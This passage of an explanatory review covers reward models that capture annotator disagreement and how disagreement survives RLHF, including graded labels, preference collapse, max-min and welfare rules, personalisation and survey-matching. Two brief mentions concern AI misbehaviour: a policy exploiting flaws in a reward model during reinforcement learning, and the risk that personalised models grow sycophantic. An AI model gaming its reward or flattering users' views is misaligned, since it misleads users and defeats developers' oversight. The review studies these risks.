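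The anchors also came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, so they may have improved accuracy simply by passing on what those stronger models had learned. For the same reason, the spread of scores they help determine may partly reflect how hard a judge's verdict is to predict rather than how much people disagree.

This paper used its reward models to select replies and to train a policy. In both tests, a separate reward model, not human judges, scored general quality. In the selection test, a small Llama model wrote several replies to each prompt and the paper's reward model picked the best. Picking by a lower percentile led to higher scores from the separate model. In reinforcement learning, the plain mean-and-variance model soon led the policy to exploit flaws in the reward, while the models with anchors gave stable results.

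### Learning from graded labels

Zhang and colleagues made fuller use of the labels that annotators had already given. DPL's original loss records only who won a comparison, so it ignores the ties in MultiPref and the difference between slight and significant preferences. Zhang and colleagues model the difference between two scores as normal, with mean μ<sub>a</sub> − μ<sub>b</sub> and variance

$$s_a^2 + s_b^2 - 2\rho\, s_a s_b$$

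They then divide the possible differences into five intervals. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference for *a*, and 1.5 or more means a significant preference for *a*. The intervals below −0.5 work the same way for *b*. The area under the curve in each interval is the predicted share of annotators who give that label.

The table applies these intervals to the earlier example, with ρ set to 0.

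| Label | Both standard deviations 0.5 | Standard deviation of *a* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* significantly better | 24% | 40% |
| *a* slightly better | 52% | 19% |
| Tie | 22% | 17% |
| *b* slightly better | 2% | 12% |
| *b* significantly better | under 0.1% | 11% |

A wide spread now shows up in the labels on a single pair, as strong preferences on both sides. The fixed thresholds also set the scale of the scores, so multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number changes the predictions. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted shares and the shares of annotators who gave each label, so each pair has one target that combines all its labels.

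The correlation ρ accounts for the same person judging both replies. If *a* and *b* express the same divisive opinion, someone who dislikes one will probably dislike the other. Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 2 and *a*'s mean is 1 higher. Then *a* would win 64% of the time if the scores were independent, but 87% if their correlation were 0.9. Without the correlation, a model could fit a lopsided vote between two similar replies only by making their standard deviations too small or the gap between their means too large. Zhang and colleagues set ρ from the share of annotators who called a tie and used it only in training.

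They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2, where annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5, to predict the share of annotators who would give each score. This is a more direct way to learn a distribution, since the data contain several ratings of the same reply. To find divisive replies, they multiplied the predicted probability of a 1 by the predicted probability of a 5. The product is 0.09 if the model gives each score a probability of 30%, but only 0.02 if it gives them 5% and 40%.

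As in their test of standard reward models, they measured AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is how often a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divided than a random other pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A small reward gap again counted as a sign of division, as did large standard deviations for mean-and-variance models. Accuracy in the table is the share of annotators' preferences that the model predicted correctly.

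| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, DPL loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-score classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

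The best distributional model beat the best Bradley–Terry model by 0.16 on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. Models trained with the original DPL loss predicted preferences poorly. In other researchers' later experiments, a mean-and-variance model trained on soft labels matched Bradley–Terry models, so the poor result may be due more to the training setup than to the method.

Much of the gain on MultiPref depends on the rule that a smaller reward gap signals disagreement. The single-score models did worse than guessing there because their reward gaps tended to be larger on divided pairs. A developer who noticed this during development could have reversed the rule. That would have raised the AUROC of the public model Nemotron from 0.40 to 0.60, almost matching the best distributional model. On HelpSteer2, reversing the rule would have raised the single-score models only to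 about 0.52, so the classifier would have kept its advantage. Even so, its AUROC of 0.648 means that, given one divided and one undivided pair, it ranks them the wrong way round about a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using these models to find divisive examples, which would be cheaper than having several people judge every pair. Developers could then remove those examples or treat them separately. They tried this on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts the classifier rated most divisive, 21 led some chatbots to comply and others to refuse, and eight were underspecified. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on the distributional scores.

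### Distributions without a fixed shape

Other researchers have tried to avoid assuming a normal curve. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) introduced a model that predicts a fixed set of percentiles for each reply. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), this approach has unstable tails and can produce percentiles in the wrong order, such as a 20th percentile below the 10th. Unstable tails are a particular problem when scoring replies by the 1st percentile.

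An alternative reward model uses a technique from image generators. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and reply, until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times with different noise gives 32 scores. The distribution of these scores can take any shape, including several separate clusters.

Human ratings sometimes form such clusters. In the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, Wang and colleagues found that 28% of replies had separated groups of helpfulness scores, and 24% had both low and high scores. They tested whether their model reproduced these patterns by measuring how far its predicted scores were from the real ones, which range from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every reply. For correctness, the model beat this baseline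 on one measure of distance but did slightly worse on two others. The test didn't include a DPL model, so it doesn't show that a free shape is better than a normal curve.

The model produced separated clusters for 63% of the replies that had received both low and high helpfulness scores, but also for 38% of the replies whose scores were at most 1 point apart. Separated clusters are therefore weak evidence that annotators disagreed about a particular reply.

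The theorem on comparisons also limits this approach. Where the data contained only preferences, Wang and colleagues had to invent the scores that the model learned to reproduce. They centred the scores on zero and placed the preferred reply 1 point above the other. A cluster in that version's output may mean only that the model can't tell whether the reply would win.

The gains over simpler models have so far been small. Across several benchmarks, the version trained on ratings averaged 66.2, while an earlier model that assumes a normal distribution averaged 66.1. Wang and colleagues tried a milder form of low-percentile scoring, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean. This improved results by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points when the reward model was used to pick the best of several replies. The spread was much more useful for deciding when to trust the reward model. Having it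 abstain on the 30% of choices where the distributions overlapped most raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points on one benchmark.

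## Turning many scores into one trained model

A reward model that records disagreement will not necessarily produce a chatbot that reflects it. Reinforcement learning needs one number per reply, so the developer first has to reduce a spread of scores, or the outputs of several annotator-specific heads, to a single reward. Training on that reward then changes the proportions of different views again. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) says it is unclear whether a policy trained on one distributional reward model would learn the same distribution.

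### What training does to a 60/40 split

With a penalty for leaving the starting model, the ideal policy multiplies each reply's original probability by *e*<sup>βr</sup>, where *r* is the reply's reward and β the optimization strength. For two replies, it helps to look at the odds. If a share *p* of annotators prefers *a* to *b* and the reward gap matches that share, the gap is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and

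$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta}$$

With a 60/40 split, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.5 and the matching gap is 0.41. The table shows how often the trained policy gives *a* when it chooses between these two replies.

| Optimization strength β | Starting model gives *a* 50% of the time | 10% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 93% |
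| 3 | 77% | 27% | 97% |
| 10 | 98% | 86% | 99.8% |

The policy reproduces the annotators' split only in the first cell, where the starting odds are equal and the strength is 1. At strength 10, the policy almost never gives the minority's reply, even though the reward model matches the split perfectly.

Instead of using reinforcement learning, developers can have the starting model write *N* replies and show the user the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues treat this method, called best-of-*N*, as another form of optimization pressure, with *N* in the role of β. Best-of-*N* ignores the size of the reward gap, so it loses all the information that soft labels put there. If the starting model is equally likely to write *a* or *b*, best-of-4 returns *a* about 94% of the time, whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer it.

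### Preference collapse and a proposed correction

The other columns of the table show a distortion that comes from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. If the starting model almost never gives a particular reply, the trained policy will almost never give it either, however many annotators prefer it. They show that neither a perfect reward model nor replacing the KL penalty with another distance measure from the same family fixes this. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

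To see how common lopsided starting odds are, Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B write pairs of replies to the same prompts. The starting models usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' predicted preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is part of the cause, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If each token has a probability of about one fifth, ten extra tokens make a reply roughly ten million times less likely.

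These odds are weaker evidence of lost opinions than they seem. A model can argue for a higher minimum wage half the time and still give each reply that does so a tiny probability, because thousands of different replies can make that argument. A minority view collapses only if the starting model gives little total probability to the replies that express it.

The proposed correction, preference-matching regularization, replaces the penalty for leaving the starting model with a bonus for varied output:

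$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a standard measure of how varied its replies are. The solution is π(*y* | *x*) ∝ *e*<sup>r(x,y)</sup>, which doesn't depend on the starting model. A reward gap of 0.41 between two replies therefore gives a 60/40 split whatever the starting odds were. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) reaches a related objective by assuming that annotators' choices depend directly on the ideal language model's probabilities. It also adds an entropy term and presents it as a correction to standard training.

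In practice, removing the starting model can make the text unreadable, because most strings of tokens are nonsense and reward models haven't learned to score them. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is, where lower is usually better) of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the bonus to replies that the starting model gives at least a minimum probability and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

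This version reduced the divergence between the policy's odds and the reward model's predictions from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, where 0 would be a perfect match, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. It also lengthened Llama's replies from an average of 108 tokens to 254. The measure compares the policy with the reward model rather than with people, so if the reward model is as confident about divided pairs as about agreed ones, as Zhang and colleagues found with ordinary reward models, the policy will match the wrong split. Matching is also a poor goal for questions with a correct answer, because it means repeating the annotators' mistakes as often as they made them. Xiao and colleagues call for matching only where the answer depends on opinion or preference.

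### One question under six rules

Preference matching starts from a single reward. A developer who has separate scores for different people or groups must also decide how to use them. An example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose 60% of annotators support a higher minimum wage and 40% oppose it. The chatbot can argue for it, argue against it or set out both cases. Each camp scores the reply on its own side 3, the reply on the other side 0 and the balanced reply 1.6.

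| Rule | Result in the example | What users get |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | Mostly argues for the rise | One main reply, here the larger camp's |
| Maximise the worst-off group's score | Gives the balanced reply | One compromise, if a good one exists |
| Combine scores through a welfare function | Argues for the rise or gives the balanced reply, depending on the function | One reply, often a compromise |
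| Match the population's answers | Argues for it in 60% of samples and against it in 40% | Varied replies across samples |
| Leave divided pairs out | Depends on the starting model and the other training data | No particular pattern |
| Condition on the user | Argues for it to supporters and against it to opponents | A different reply for each user |

The results for the first three rules assume strong optimization towards the combined score.

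### Averaging, or protecting the worst-off group

The average scores in the example are 1.8 for arguing in favour, 1.6 for the balanced reply and 1.2 for arguing against. At strength 1, starting from equal odds, the policy gives the three replies 42%, 35% and 23% of the time. At strength 10 it argues in favour 88% of the time and against less than 1% of the time. A jury works the same way when a developer averages its members' scores, with each group weighted by its number of seats. Comparisons don't put different groups' scores on a common scale, so a group whose learned scores happen to be more spread out has more influence on the average.

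When everyone's comparisons are pooled, the makeup of the dataset sets these weights implicitly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured the effect with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 49%, no better than guessing, and at ten to one it was 42%. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, a minimum shortfall for each group that grows as the group's share of the data shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive.

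Their alternative maximises the score of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here *r<sub>u</sub>* is the reward model for group *u*. When the groups are unknown, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its assigned annotators and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During policy training, each update finds the group with the lowest expected reward and improves the policy for that group. Low-percentile scoring is similar, but it uses the spread of a reply's scores without identifying who gave the low ones.

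In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas no reply can satisfy both a group that wants an argument for a higher minimum wage and a group that wants an argument against it.

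They also trained Tulu2-7B, a larger model, on three datasets that each combined two groups with different preferences. GPT-4 used each group's preferences to compare the trained models' replies with the original model's. For the group that was the minority in the ten-to-one data, the max-min policy won 56% to 60% of the time, while a policy trained on a single reward from that data won 45% to 46%. But the paper describes the max-min training data as evenly mixed, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on equal groups. That policy won 52% to 54% of the time, which reduces the max-min advantage to 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, this difference could be due to chance.

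Like low-percentile scoring, the rule also depends on knowing which group is worst off, and comparisons can't show this because they don't fix a common zero point. In the example, adding 2 to every score from the opponents wouldn't change any of their predicted choices. But it would make the opponents look better off, and the rule, leaving aside the penalty, would switch from always giving the balanced reply to arguing for the rise in two-thirds of samples. Averaging avoids this problem because the added constant raises all three averages equally.

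The rule doesn't always produce a compromise either. If both camps scored the balanced reply below 1.5, the policy could do better by arguing each side half the time, which would give both camps an expected score of 1.5.

### Choosing a statement that a group can accept

A welfare function allows positions between the average and the minimum. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used this family of functions:

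$$W_\alpha = \left[\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted agreement of person *i* and α is the aversion to inequality. The function is the average at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the score of the person who agrees least as α grows without limit. In the minimum-wage example, the choice switches from the reply arguing in favour to the balanced reply once α passes about 0.19.

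Researchers at DeepMind recruited small groups of people in the UK and asked them questions such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Each person wrote a short opinion. A language model with 70 billion parameters generated 16 candidate consensus statements from these opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, given that person's own opinion. The welfare function combined the predictions, and the group rated the winning statement.

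About half the time, members of a group began on different sides of the question. In 41% of those cases, the model produced at least one statement that everyone in the group agreed with. Participants preferred their favourite statement from the model to their favourite opinion from another participant 65% of the time, though participants had written their opinions to state their views, not to find a consensus.

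The statements depended on whose opinions the model had read. When the researchers left out some people's opinions without telling them, those people's agreement with the statements was about half a point lower on a 7-point scale, while their ratings of the statements' quality barely changed. Choosing among the 16 statements brought a small, statistically significant gain in agreement, but the earlier step of training the model on highly rated statements brought a larger one.

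The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to a group's average or lowest agreement. Bakker and colleagues explain that even statements chosen by the average took both majority and minority views into account. All the functions tend to choose a statement that appeals to nearly everyone, and they are more likely to choose different statements when every candidate disappoints someone.

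Bakker and colleagues also warn that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous or use it to justify an action that the minority opposed. The method needs the opinions of the people concerned each time, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't have. The reward model only selects among finished statements, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a policy were trained on the welfare score.

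### Matching the spread of answers

Yao and colleagues' method, group distributional preference optimization, aims for variety instead of compromise. (It shares the abbreviation GDPO with the unrelated soft-label method based on geometric averages.) The model first generates a belief, such as "very bad job" or "somewhat good job", and then writes a reply to support it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\, p(y \mid b, x)$$

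One part of the loss pushes the probability of each belief towards its share in the population. The other part applies the DPO loss to pairs of replies that support the same belief, so replies that support different beliefs no longer compete.

They built training data from surveys in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, using GPT-3.5 to write the questions and replies as dialogue. The table gives results on the US questions for Pythia-2.8B, a small model. Distance measures how far the model's beliefs were from the survey answers, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Consistency is the share of replies that GPT-4o judged to express the belief the model had just generated.

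| Training | Distance from survey answers | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.122 | 47% |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 0.352 | 47% |
| Supervised training, then the group method | 0.068 | 58% |

DPO undid much of what supervised training had achieved. During DPO, the reward gap was negative and kept falling for pairs whose preferred reply expressed the least common belief. The group method brought the model closer to the survey answers in all three countries, and also worked better than DPO on real film ratings and reviews.

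About four in ten replies didn't express the beliefs that the model had generated first, which is a serious limitation because the distance measures only those beliefs. The opinions that users read could therefore be spread quite differently from those in the survey. The method also needs data with explicit beliefs and a separate model for each population. Even if it worked perfectly, a user who asked once would see one opinion and no sign that others exist.

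A model can vary its replies without giving many users an answer they reject. In Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study, the reply in the third position was the top choice for only 14 of 107 prompts, but at least two of the three participants accepted it for 73 prompts. Varying replies only among those that most people accept is easier to defend than including every opinion in proportion to its popularity.

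### Leaving divided pairs out

A developer can avoid choosing between groups of annotators by removing the pairs they disagree on. The GDPO based on geometric averages is a gradual version of this. In the RA-DPO experiments on sexist posts, removing disagreement had no clear benefit of its own.

Removing a pair doesn't make the policy neutral on that question, which is the main problem for chatbots. If the starting model argues for a higher minimum wage 80% of the time and every minimum-wage pair is dropped, nothing in the training data directly changes that rate. Training on other topics may still change it, because the reward model generalises from them.

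### Giving each user a different reply

The remaining rule allows different answers for different users. A personalised reward model takes information about the user as an extra input, and the policy can use the same information to decide how to reply.

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, infers this information from a user's past choices. An encoder network reads a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over *z*, a short list of numbers that summarises the user's preferences. The reward model then scores replies as *r*(*x*, *y*, *z*). Training rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices and penalises distributions of *z* that are far from a common starting distribution. When the encoder has little evidence about a user, the distribution stays broad and the predictions stay close to those for a typical user.

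Low-rank personal rewards use a simpler structure. Every user's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared rewards:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\, r_k(x,y)$$

For the necklace question, suppose one shared reward measures detail and gives the long reply 2 and the short one 0, while another measures directness and gives them 0 and 1.5. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would get the long reply (1.6 against 0.3), while a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would get the short one (1.05 against 0.6). A low-rank model like this needs far fewer comparisons per person than an annotator-specific head, which works in much the same way but may have hundreds of weights to learn. However, a few shared rewards will capture the most common differences first, and a user with unusual preferences may not fit any combination of them.

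A language model can be personalised without a reward model. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) builds a profile of how strongly a user's or group's texts support or oppose values such as benevolence and fairness. It then instructs a language model to reply in line with that profile. In one of the better results, profiles raised the model Phi-4's accuracy in predicting survey answers from 44.5% to 57.4% for one attribute, religion. Control was uneven across ten models. Models responded differently to instructions to support a value and instructions to oppose it, and when a profile combined several values, a strong one tended to dominate the others.

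Any of these methods can also misjudge the user. When Kim and colleagues asked several language models to rate how strongly texts expressed a value, the models disagreed 48% of the time about whether a text supported or opposed it. Having the models rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%, which is still a lot of error to build into a profile. A new user has no history to learn from, and someone's tastes in one area may be weak evidence of their views in another.

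Even with accurate profiles, personalisation preserves disagreement only across the whole population of users. In the minimum-wage example, supporters of a rise would read the case for it, and opponents would read the case against it. Both groups would be satisfied, but neither would learn from the chatbot that the other exists. A profile that includes a user's opinions also gives the policy the information it needs to agree with that user, so researchers have to test directly whether personalisation increases sycophancy.

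## Effects on stated opinions and other behaviour

Whatever rule developers use to combine annotators' scores, they have to test the trained model to see what changed. Its stated opinions are the easiest thing to test, because researchers can ask the model survey questions and compare the distribution of its answers with a population's.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked people what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. Suppose a model answers the same question many times, choosing "a top priority" 90% of the time and "important, but not a top priority" the other 10%. The table compares these invented figures with the real survey answers, rounded to whole percentages. Each running total is the sum of the shares up to and including that answer.

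| | Top priority | Important, but not top | Lower priority | Should not be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 34% | 8% | 4% |
| Model | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| People, running total | 54% | 88% | 96% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap between running totals | 36 points | 12 points | 4 points | 0 |

The Wasserstein distance, a common measure for answers that have an order, is the sum of these gaps:

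$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_k - G_k| = 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.52$$

Here *K* is the number of possible answers, and *F<sub>k</sub>* and *G<sub>k</sub>* are the two running totals at answer *k*. The result means that the model's answers would have to move by about half a step each, on average, to match the people's. Some researchers divide by the largest possible distance, here three steps, and would report 0.17. A model that always gave the most popular answer would have a distance of 0.62, so the distance depends on how well a model matches the spread of people's answers as well as the most popular one.

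Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers and measures what share of them would have to change, which is 0.36 here. If a model moved 20 percentage points from "a top priority" to either the next answer or "should not be done", the total variation distance would be 0.20. The Wasserstein distance would be 0.20 for the first move and 0.60 for the second.

### Training a model on survey answers

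The most direct way to teach a model how people are divided is to train it on their survey answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from 2024. The data came from OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. Jo used 70% of the questions for training, 15% to choose the best version of the model and 15% for the final test. For each question, training minimised

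$$L = -\sum_{v} P(v)\,\log Q(v)$$

where *P*(*v*) is the share of people who chose answer *v* and *Q*(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to that answer's letter. This is the soft-label loss with more than two options. The method involves no reward model, and nobody compares replies.

Jo also tried adjusting the model's temperature, which changes how evenly its answers are spread but not which answer is most likely. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers. Jo doesn't say whether the distances were divided by their maximum, so they are best compared with one another.

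| Version of the model | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 |
| Original, one temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Original, best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, tested on its training questions | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, tested on new questions | 0.13 |

The fine-tuned model did almost as well on new questions as on those it had trained on, so it had not just memorised the answers. But adjusting the original model's temperature, with one setting for all questions, achieved more than half of the improvement that fine-tuning did. That suggests much of the original model's error came from putting too much probability on one answer, and less of it from favouring the wrong one. Choosing a temperature for each question did slightly better than fine-tuning, but it requires knowing how people answered that question.

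In a harder test, Jo trained a separate version of the model on each of eight topics, such as religion, gender and the environment, and tested each version on the other topics. In nearly every combination, training on one topic brought the model's answers on another closer to people's. Some of the largest gains came from training on questions about politics or COVID-19 and testing on questions about trust in institutions. Jo attributes this to links between people's opinions on these topics. But Jo compared the trained versions with the original model at its usual temperature, so part of the improvement may come from the model becoming less certain about everything.

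This general loss of certainty could also be a side effect of the fine-tuning. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with one right answer per question, the fine-tuned model was less accurate in almost all of the 15 subjects Jo reports, and it spread its probability more widely over the answers. Jo hypothesizes that training on answer letters interfered with the model's use of letters in other multiple-choice tests.

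Jo then asked both versions eight open questions, including what they thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 replies to each. The two versions' replies showed no discernible difference, even though training had changed which letters the model chose in a survey. This check was informal and used one small model, but it suggests that survey answers may not reflect the opinions users will read. Yao and colleagues' method had a similar weakness, since about four in ten replies didn't express the belief the model had just generated.

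Training on short written answers had more effect on the model's prose. Jo used 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people answered. For example, when asked to name something people read besides books, 49 people said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Jo trained the model on a tenth of the questions and measured total variation distance after grouping answers with similar meanings. On new questions, the distance fell by about 0.07, to 0.67, which is still far from a match. The model also became worse at other writing, cutting off about one story in three and telling the first half of a joke without the punchline, probably because it had learned to stop after a few words.

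### Models vary less than people do

Survey questions offer a fixed list of opinions, whereas most chatbot replies express values less directly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares the values in ordinary replies from 21 language models with those that people prefer. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

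The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose among four replies. Two replies expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default reply of a Llama model. Most prompts concerned two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. A participant's score on each dimension was the average of their choices, with 0 for one end, 0.5 for a balanced reply and 1 for the other end.

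The 21 models wrote their own replies to the same prompts, and GPT-4o placed each reply on the two dimensions. In English, almost all the models' scores were in the corner for secular and self-expression values. People's scores centred on the balanced position and spread in every direction. Only 41% of people's scores were within the models' range, and the other 59% were below the lowest model on at least one dimension. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and security values.

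People's scores varied more than the models' partly because of the method. Each person's score is based on at most 20 prompts and each model's on the full set, so people's scores would vary more by chance alone. People also chose from replies written to differ, while the models generated their own. These differences in method don't explain why all the models scored on the same side of the people's average.

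This uniformity among replies limits every method that keeps disagreement, because annotators can disagree only about the replies they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith, but they can't vote for one if the model offers only secular replies. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, on average. Asking the model to write four replies that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

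The researchers then tried to steer models towards each end of the two dimensions, using four common training methods, including DPO. All four worked poorly with ordinary sets of replies, even sets drawn from 21 models, and much better with the deliberately varied ones. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the same technique for varying replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

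### Keeping every toxicity rating

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of ways to treat disagreement in chatbot training. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 prompt–reply pairs. The prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. The replies came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

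Annotators rated each reply about three times on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, and their ratings of the same reply differed in about 85% of cases. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' replies from 0 to 1. In a check of 50 replies, it agreed with two human experts 85% of the time.

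| Treatment of disagreement | Ratings or labels per prompt–reply pair | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | About 3 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round to the nearest category | 1 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 1 | −0.158 |
| Keep one annotator's rating, chosen at random | 1 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 1, for about 15% of pairs | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information that majority voting suppresses.

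But keeping every rating also produced a much larger dataset, with 5,475 toxicity ratings against at most 1,761 majority labels. The paper describes no adjustment for this, although its experiment on demographic groups gave each group the same number of ratings. The unanimous dataset was smaller still, so its size, rather than the loss of dissenting opinions, may explain most of its poor result.

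Two of the other treatments help separate the effect of keeping dissent from that of keeping more ratings. Choosing one annotator at random uses fewer ratings than keeping them all, but preserves roughly the same proportion of dissenting views because every annotator is equally likely to be chosen. This treatment did slightly worse than majority voting, so keeping dissent without keeping more ratings brought no visible benefit.

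Averaging the ratings gives one label per pair, as majority voting does, but it reduced toxicity 45% more than majority voting and nearly matched using the full set of ratings. An average uses every annotator's rating, including its strength, but it doesn't preserve disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 produce the same label as three ratings of 3.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for using all the information that annotators provide, but only weak evidence for preserving their disagreement. A fairer test would train on the same number of comparisons under each treatment. The number of labels only roughly indicates how much training data each treatment had, because DPO needs pairs of better and worse replies, and the treatments may have produced different numbers of pairs.

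The treatments had no consistent effect on general knowledge. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the largest model gained 2.5 points from training on every rating and lost 3.6 from training on majority votes. Llama-3-8B lost 0.5 points from training on every rating and gained 0.7 from training on majority votes.

In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. This confirms that changing the labels changes a model's behaviour, though the effect was small compared with the reduction expected from training on either group's ratings.

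Toxicity also overlaps with agreement in this study. One prompt asked why women of a particular nationality were so aggressive and stupid, and the reply accepted the insult and explained it. A model that learns to avoid such replies will agree less with hostile users. But the researchers didn't test matching prompts from users with the opposite attitude, so the models may have become more polite to everyone without becoming less likely to agree.

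### Replies that both sides approve of

A developer could aim for replies that people on both sides of an issue find acceptable, without trying to reproduce how the population is divided. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such replies exist. They took ten questions from Reddit on each of 20 contested US issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. Some questions were neutral, and others leaned strongly to one side.

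Each question received eight replies of about 150 words. Five were the default replies of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: an argument for each side and a balanced reply with one paragraph per side. The 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one reply on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

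| Reply | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

To find the most neutral reply, Stray and colleagues first discard any reply if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. They then choose the remaining reply with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores. On the averages in the table, Grok's default reply has a gap of 0.01, but the balanced reply scores higher with both sides. The balanced reply was the most neutral on 60% of the issues, and every issue had at least one reply that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

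On average, people approved of a reply only slightly less when it included the other side's case as well as their own. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. Some participants disliked the balance itself. One objected to a balanced reply on school vouchers, saying there were not two sides to consider. The ratings measure approval, not accuracy, and the study deliberately used questions about values.

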